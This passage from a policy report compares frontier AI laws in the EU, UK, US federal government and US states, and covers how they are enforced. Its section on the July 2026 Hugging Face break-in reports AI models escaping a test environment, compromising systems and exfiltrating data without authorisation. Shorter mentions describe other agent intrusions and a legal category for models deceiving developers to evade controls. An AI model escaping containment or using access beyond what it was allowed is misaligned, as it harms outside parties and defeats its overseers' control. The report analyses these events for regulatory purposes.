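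The effect of industry money on Congress is harder to assess. The technology site Built In reports that several companies have set up campaign groups to help elect sympathetic candidates, who could then block or reshape AI bills. The largest, Leading the Future, has backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported raising $125 million in 2025 for the midterms. Meta committed $65 million to groups active in state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums are donations and commitments, so the groups' total spending may differ.

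Lobbying alone probably does not determine what Congress passes. Many large AI and technology companies wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws in 2025, and it did not. Lobbying may well have helped keep stricter proposals from a vote, since blocking a bill takes less influence than passing one, but it has probably had more effect on what the proposals contain. The 2026 bills omit the licences that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 and let developers write their own safety frameworks.

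Fear of losing to China has had a similar effect. Supporters of preemption say that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies and help Chinese ones, but the moratorium still failed. Supporters of regulation also cite competition. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that both innovation and guardrails were necessary to stay ahead of America's adversaries (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Competition with China gives members of Congress a reason to avoid heavy rules, but they can still vote for audits and incident reports.

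### The case for restraint

Some people think Congress has been right not to act. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed in 2024 that Congress create a "learning period" with no new AI licensing system, general AI regulator or patchwork of state rules. Laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply. Legislators could then see which harms occurred and which of them existing law failed to address.

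Thierer's model was a 2004 law that limited federal safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft while the industry was young. Cruz makes a related argument based on the history of the internet. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration and Congress mostly let online businesses develop without prior approval, and American companies came to lead the world.

There is also some evidence that early AI rules would have become outdated quickly. The 2023 licensing proposal used GPT-4 as its example of a sophisticated model. Newer models far surpass GPT-4, so a law based on its abilities could now require a licence for models well behind the frontier. The legal costs, which large companies could afford, might lead smaller competitors to give up. The EU delayed its high-risk rules because standards were not ready, which also supports waiting before writing detailed requirements.

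The comparison with spacecraft is imperfect because the people at risk differ. The 2004 law limited the government's power to make rules protecting passengers, who had accepted the danger, but the government could still regulate launches to protect people on the ground. Most people whom an AI-assisted cyberattack or pathogen would harm are like those on the ground, in that they have not agreed to take the risk. Congress has also extended the spaceflight restriction several times, so a temporary learning period can last much longer than its supporters first suggest.

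Bullock's main reply is that the government no longer leaves companies alone when Congress does not act. Officials imposed the June restrictions on Anthropic using powers designed for other purposes, and gave the company little due process. He also argues that the federal government may need to regulate much more capable systems within a few years, and that it cannot build the expertise to do so in days or even months.

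The case for restraint is strongest against licences and detailed technical standards, which could lock today's mistakes into law. It is much weaker against incident reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. These would give Congress the information that a learning period is supposed to produce, and companies could comply without waiting for permission to release a model. Congress also did not clearly choose restraint as a policy. In July 2025, the Senate voted overwhelmingly to remove a provision that would have written a version of it into law.

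### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and will take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says that AI was rarely the main campaign issue, but that the results could still lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, that groups favouring safety rules had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

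The most immediate change is that Democratic leaders will decide which bills get a vote and Democrats will chair the committees. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A committee could demand the secret framework for reviewing frontier models, question officials about the restrictions on Anthropic, or ask developers for unpublished test results. The administration could resist a subpoena, and a court fight might take years, but company executives would find it harder to refuse.

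Republicans have also lost their best chance of passing broad preemption without strong federal duties. They could still insist on some preemption in exchange for their votes, because most bills will continue to need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have to decide how much to concede. Trahan and her Democratic co-sponsors have accepted limited preemption, but colleagues who opposed the June draft may now feel able to hold out for better terms.

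Any bill also needs Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. In November, Trump accepted guardrails in one statement and rejected robust regulation in another. That leaves room for a narrow law on national security risks but makes a general AI regulator very unlikely. The FRONTIER Act, or something close to it, is therefore a plausible starting point in 2027. Trump might accept it in exchange for uniform national rules, although its limits on emergency orders would reduce the discretion his administration has used.

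Democrats could instead attach frontier rules to the annual defence bill, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025. Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to block the rules. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because Congress had refused to repeal online platforms' protection from liability, and Congress overrode him with votes from both parties.

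## How much do US state laws make up for the lack of a federal one?

State laws fill part of the gap. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Only California's was in force in 2026, and none of the three lets the state test models itself or block a release because the model is dangerous.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

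California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. The state legislature passed the bill, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), developers would have had to hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the list of covered models, and cloud companies would have had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model.

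If a model caused deaths, injuries or damage to property, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat offence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he accepted that California might have to regulate alone if Congress did not act.

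Newsom then commissioned the expert report that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener based SB 53 on some of its recommendations. The new bill had no ban on dangerous releases, no shutdown requirement, no board and no checks by cloud companies. Before the final vote, legislators also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom's objection about small but dangerous models also applies to the law he signed.

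### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Large developers must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they manage the risks of using their models internally. The law does not set a limit on risk or require any particular safeguard beyond what the developer promises. A developer can weaken those promises later, but must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

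Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally, normally every three months, but the public cannot see these summaries.

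Every frontier developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to this office. The law lists four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

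A thief could therefore copy the weights of a frontier model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt.

SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Those amendments removed contractors' protection entirely. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct and may not cover dangers that break no law.

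Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to publish and report, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each violation can cost them at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### New York and Illinois

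New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

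The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53, including both thresholds and the definition of a critical safety incident. It has no whistleblower section, but it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, that can add reporting requirements without another vote in the legislature.

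A large developer must also file a statement of its owners and contacts with this office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the bill does not let the office reject a filing on the grounds that a model is unsafe. A company that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees it owes.

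Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Act made Illinois the first state to require an independent auditor to check large developers' compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California had earlier dropped this requirement twice.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
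|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

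The Illinois reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

Connecticut also passed a law in 2026 that affects frontier developers, SB 5, but it mostly concerns other subjects, such as chatbots and AI in employment. The law firm O'Melveny lists protection for frontier AI whistleblowers among SB 5's provisions. CSIS also names frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

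### Which models the thresholds cover

Model A falls below the threshold, however rich its developer is. Under SB 53, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) count towards the total, so Model A could still reach the threshold if its developer added 8.2 × 10^25 operations to the original 1.8 × 10^25.

Model B is a frontier model. If its developer had revenue of $300 million, California would require a basic transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework. If revenue were above $500 million, California would require the full set, including a framework.

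If one large company had developed both models, SB 53 would encourage but not require it to report a critical incident involving Model A. But the law's whistleblower section covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so it would still protect a member of the company's safety team who warned the attorney general about Model A.

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. It noted that DeepSeek's latest models had not, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

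### Enforcement in the first year

The first public allegation that a developer had breached SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. There is no public record of the office suing or fining a developer under SB 53 since then.

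The dispute was about how to interpret one condition in a framework that OpenAI itself wrote, so the vagueness SB 53 permits also makes the law harder to enforce.

SB 53 faced a more serious test in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California decided that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). It fell outside the definition of a reportable incident because it apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident in 2025 to cover only those that caused actual harm. Wiener has since argued that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

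In a letter of 4 August, fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI and criticised it for failing to confirm that its "secure and isolated" environment really was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that state's support. The attorneys general of Iowa and Pennsylvania are both Republicans, and neither state has a frontier AI law. State attorneys general can investigate companies under general consumer protection law, so a company that does not have to report under SB 53 may still have to answer a state's questions.

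The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported to California, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

### The federal campaign against state laws

President Trump tried to stop state AI laws by executive order on 11 December 2025, after Congress had failed to override them. He told agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the department set it up in January 2026. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

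The money came from a $42 billion programme that had allocated about $1.9 billion to California, $1 billion to Illinois and $0.7 billion to New York. The threat applied only to what was left after states had paid to build networks. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Pritzker still signed the Illinois law in July.

White House pressure seems to have worked better on Republican states. In February 2026, the White House told legislators in Utah that it opposed a Republican's bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The bill did not become law. The White House could apply this pressure without a lawsuit, and Republican legislators had more to lose from a quarrel with the president.

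The administration's main success in court concerned a different kind of law, Colorado's rules for AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. xAI sued, the Justice Department joined the case, and a court paused enforcement before the rules took effect. Colorado then replaced them with a narrower law that starts in January 2027, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. The pause was not a ruling that the original law was unconstitutional, and it gives little indication of how a court would treat SB 53, which California was still implementing in November 2026.

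The Justice Department would have a harder case against the frontier laws, because it would have to rely on a federal statute or the Constitution. One argument is that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pig housing even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A stronger argument might be that compulsory reports violate free speech, since in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain content. SB 53's reports are more factual, which should help California. In March 2026, a judge also refused xAI's request to suspend the state's separate law on training data summaries while the company challenged it.

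### Is this a national standard?

Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have largely followed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere. OpenAI supports this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

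For published documents, state law largely makes up for the lack of a federal one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, but they could not avoid SB 53 simply by moving to Texas, because they would still want Californian customers. Once they publish a framework, people in every other state can read it too. But Texas has no right to see what a company tells California confidentially about its internal models, although California may pass incident reports to the federal government.

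Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 puts into law what large companies already say they do. This still has some value, because a company can no longer quietly abandon its promises when a competitor pulls ahead. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But disclosure reduces risk only if someone checks the documents and acts on what they find.

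States have little capacity to make up for the lack of a federal law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 gives it no right to examine a model. The office has started to hire specialists, including a researcher who worked on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing the law. The report concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents. New York's fee-funded office could help from 2027 and Illinois's auditors from 2028, but neither state will have federal testers' access to classified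 information.

The objection that companies face a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier AI laws than for state AI laws in general. A developer can write one framework for all three states, work to the 72-hour deadline and send similar reports to each. This takes extra legal work, but a company with $500 million in revenue can afford it. SB 53 also bars California cities from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk and lets the state accept an equivalent federal system for incident reports.

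The laws could still diverge. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several bills that California legislators introduced on 7 December 2026. AB 1, which the Assembly's speaker supports, would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and delay their use of new models in that research. Legislators also want independent safety auditors to work inside the leading companies, according to *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026).

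Limits on research would be a much harder test of California's influence than SB 53 has been. A company might avoid such limits by moving the research out of California, whereas it cannot avoid a disclosure law like SB 53 by moving its headquarters.

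## How would the three systems treat the same model and the same incident?

Under the rules in force in December 2026, the developer of Model B would deal with the European Commission from the start of training, and California would require it to publish and follow a safety framework. No AI law would require it to tell the British or US federal governments anything, although releasing the model without the US federal government's agreement would be risky. All these governments have the least control before a model is released. OpenAI's models, for example, were still being tested internally when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

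### From training to refusal

Model B took 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train. Suppose its developer is a US company with an annual turnover of €20 billion that has signed the whole EU Code of Practice and offers the model in the EU, the UK and the US. Suppose too that the National Security Agency (NSA) finds the model good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model".

| Stage | European Union | United Kingdom | US federal government | California | Who could stop it |
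|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations; give the AI Office the safety framework about five weeks later | No duty | No duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Nobody has an express power to halt training |
| Internal use | Keep risks acceptable, protect the weights and answer the AI Office's questions | No duty | No duty | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Nobody outright, but the Commission can require safeguards after an evaluation |
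| Testing before release | Complete the full risk assessment, normally with outside testers | Give AISI access, if the company agrees | Give the government access for up to 30 days, if the company agrees | Carry out the tests promised in the framework | The Commission, by an interim order in urgent cases |
| Release | Give the AI Office the Model Report by release day | No duty specific to AI | No filing, but in practice officials expect to agree | Publish a transparency report by release day | The Commission; the Commerce Department, through export controls |
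| Serious incident | Tell the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty specific to AI | No general duty | Tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The Commission; the Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Refusal to cooperate | Fine of up to €600 million | No penalty for refusing AISI | No penalty under the June order | Up to $1 million for each breach of the duties to publish and report | The Commission; the Commerce Department, through export controls |

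In a ten-week training run, Model B would pass the EU's threshold on the fourth day and California's in the sixth week. Its developer would have notified the Commission around the start of the run, but SB 53 does not require it to notify California of a training run.

The two laws also differ on reporting incidents. Suppose criminals use Model B to shut down a European hospital's computers, and one patient dies. The company would have 10 days to tell the AI Office after learning that its model was involved. It would probably not have to tell California, because one death is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm, and the loss-of-control category does not cover an attack that people directed.

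If the company refused to cooperate, the Commission could fine it for the refusal alone. In Britain, the company could refuse AISI access and still launch the model immediately. In the United States, refusing early access would break no federal AI law, but the Commerce Department might send the company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. California cannot examine the model under SB 53, though its attorney general can demand documents under more general powers.

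### Model A and open weights

Model A, with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Its developer would have the same duties to the Commission as for Model B unless it persuaded the Commission that the model was not among the most advanced. It would have almost no duties to California for this model. Model A could still be a covered frontier model if it were unusually good at hacking, and AISI could ask to test it for the same reason. But for an average model of this size, only the EU would impose duties specific to its developer.

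Publishing the weights would not exempt either model from the EU's rules, or Model B from California's. But the last three rows of the table would have much less effect, because nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. American export rules generally do not cover published technology, so the Commerce Department would have to act before the weights were released. The developer would also struggle to report incidents, since it cannot see what people do with a model that runs on their own computers.

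AISI or the AI Office could test the model more easily, because they could download it without asking, but by then it would be too late to prevent the release. Most of the useful control over an open model comes before publication, when the Commission has only its emergency powers and the American review is officially voluntary.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls, compromised parts of the company's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face. No human had told them to attack anyone, and they were mostly looking for answers to the test.

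The news site Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. An internal research model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part and copied some private test data to a public page.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. It did not yet know who was responsible and had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July. OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and publicly disclosed its role the next day. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

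An earlier warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet, which they should not have been able to do. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed.

European officials learned about the incident from OpenAI. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about incidents before making them public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic had disclosed the day before that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during security tests. In both cases, regulators depended on the developer to notice what its models had done and disclose it.

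### Did the AI Act apply?

The answer depends largely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described its research model as an internal prototype that was "never intended for public release". If the exemption covers that model, the Act may have applied less to it than to the other models involved, even though it did the most harm.

The Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had already released it and had to manage its systemic risks. The prototype might also count as a version of a released model if the two shared a pre-training run. OpenAI has said that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not establish whether they shared one.

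It is also uncertain whether this was a "serious incident". Nobody died, and the Act's definition does not mention hacking as such, but the Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches. If the Code's five-day deadline for such breaches applied, OpenAI had until 25 July, and the officials' account suggests that it reported in time. Herbosch (2026), in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

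OpenAI's later reports show how hard it is to tell which incidents must be reported. In September, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that a dormant website filling up with agents' messages met the legal definition of a serious incident. The same month, a Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, although it was in contact with the AI Office about it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

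The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August, so it could not have used them in July even if the Act applied then. OpenAI could object to a fine for anything that happened before that date. It would have a much weaker objection to answering questions about its current safeguards, which may be why the Commission has started with those questions.

### What each government did

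The Commission first relied on documents the companies chose to share. It judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October. If the answers are still poor, the Commission can evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether it could insist on seeing the prototype depends on the same dispute over the exemption.

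Britain's AISI had relevant knowledge but no legal power over OpenAI. OpenAI's July statement cited AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long, complex cyber operations. AISI could ask how OpenAI contained such models, or ask to test the prototype, but OpenAI had no duty to agree. If the stolen data included personal data about people in Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office might have had a case, but it would have examined only how OpenAI handled that data, which is a small part of what went wrong.

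At the US federal level, the June order did not cover the case, because OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype. The Justice Department could consider the hacking laws, but the security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out that these usually require someone to have knowingly broken into a system (Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended an attack on Hugging Face.

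Export controls might have applied to the prototype. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees, so a similar letter could have barred OpenAI's foreign staff from using the prototype. That would have disrupted the research without making the test environment safer, and the legal basis would have been as doubtful as it was for the Anthropic letter.

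Soares reports that some members of Congress have proposed requiring a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend or shut down a dangerous model. A kill switch would have helped only after OpenAI knew something was wrong, and the company's alert came three days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

California has gone furthest, although SB 53 did not cover the incident. OpenAI originally opposed the law but in late August asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

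Attorney General Rob Bonta then used other powers. He opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November, he sued the company, and his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal claim over harm to the community (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

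Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over most other developers, because the company signed a binding agreement when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement contains security commitments, including a committee to review each model's safety (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). The court has not yet ruled, and the lawsuit may take years. But a state used general law to bring the first major case over a frontier model's behaviour while the Commission, which has a statute written for such models, was still asking questions.

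### Where the differences are legal and where they are practical

The largest legal difference is that only the European Commission has a clear legal right to examine a model against the developer's wishes.

These differences have mattered less before release than the table suggests. AISI has tested dozens of models without the power to require access, while the Commission had not announced an evaluation by early December. Before August, the Commission also needed developers' consent. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. US federal officials held back two companies' models that month without an AI statute to rely on. A developer that wants to sell in all three places will also prepare much of the same safety evidence for the AI Office and California.

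Weak law matters more when a company refuses to cooperate. OpenAI briefed the Commission, published a technical report and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour. If a company in its position had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have been unable to trace the attack. The Commission could punish such silence if the Act applied, but SB 53 apparently would not have required the company to report the incident.

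### The gap in the rules on internal use

None of these governments has good rules for a powerful model that only its developer uses. The EU's duties depend largely on whether a model is placed on the market, the American review depends on a planned release, and AISI's tests depend on the developer's consent. California comes closest, because SB 53 covers the risks of internal use even if the company never sells the model. But the company writes the assessments, and the state receives only summaries.

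The timing of reports is also a problem. OpenAI traced the first unauthorised messages between its agents to 12 May and detected the wider intrusion on 19 July, 68 days later. The whole episode could have fallen between two quarterly summaries to California. The EU's Model Report is due only at release, so it would not have informed regulators any sooner.

Later reports describe AI agents getting into government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. Like the Hugging Face attack, these intrusions could fall outside SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. If the agents were running on an unreleased research model, the developer could also argue that the EU's exemption applied.

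Hennis points out that signatories to the EU's Code must already consider "near misses" when they look for new risks, and must reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that risks are no longer acceptable. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's team noticed in May looks like a near miss. But the Code's reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents, so a company can deal with a near miss without sending the AI Office a separate report.

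A better rule would require a report whenever a model gets past the controls meant to contain it and reaches an outside system without permission, even if no one is harmed. OpenAI would then have had to tell regulators in late May, if its staff had passed on what they saw. The rule would need to cover unreleased models and require reports within days.

Such a rule might bring regulators many reports about minor events, since OpenAI's review found a few cases in other tests where models had used exposed passwords or keys to enter outside accounts. Companies might also monitor their models less closely if every discovery created legal work. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by accepting short initial reports and penalising concealment more heavily than the escape itself. Regulators would still need staff who could recognise a serious report among the minor ones, which OpenAI's security team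 failed to do in early July.

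## What is known about the effects of these rules on safety and innovation?

The rules have changed what AI developers publish, but there is hardly any evidence yet that they have made frontier models safer. There is also little evidence on their costs, and the best of it is about older laws. The United States was far ahead of Europe in AI investment and model production long before the AI Act, so the Act did not create that lead, although it could widen it.

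### Training summaries

The clearest change is in the public summaries of training content that the AI Act has required for new models since August 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five against 242 criteria. The summary for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest for transparency, at 93%, while the Phi-4 document scored 33%. The Phi-4 document's response to the template's question about public data was that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

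Some large developers had instead published a few lines about their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found these far less detailed than the EU template. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that the developers were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission could not yet enforce the disclosure duty.

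More summaries appeared late that year. Maynard, who compiles them in a data set, counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers, which by then included Google, Meta and OpenAI. By the start of enforcement in August 2026, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group had assessed 39 summaries and 20 were still missing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Anthropic and Mistral now had summaries too, though the researchers struggled to find them. AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, still lists models without a summary, including Claude Opus 4.6 and several from Google.

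Companies almost certainly produced these documents because of the Act, since the documents follow a template that the AI Office wrote for it. The threat of fines may have made companies publish them, but this is less certain. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out the requirements, so they may just have needed more time to comply.

Smaller developers often do little more than mention the law. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 English-language documentation pages on Hugging Face that refer to the Act. In 1,128 of them, the reference mainly states briefly who is responsible for compliance, without explaining how they comply.

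### Safety frameworks

It is harder to tell whether the law has improved companies' safety frameworks. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). SB 53 had not taken effect at that point, and many of these companies had promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024. The EU's Code may have encouraged some of the later ones.

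*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use. The criteria are not those of the Code or SB 53, so a low score does not mean that a company broke the law. The scores also measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do.

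*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall. In the revisions that came with some explanation, the company did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research. It removed that criterion while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

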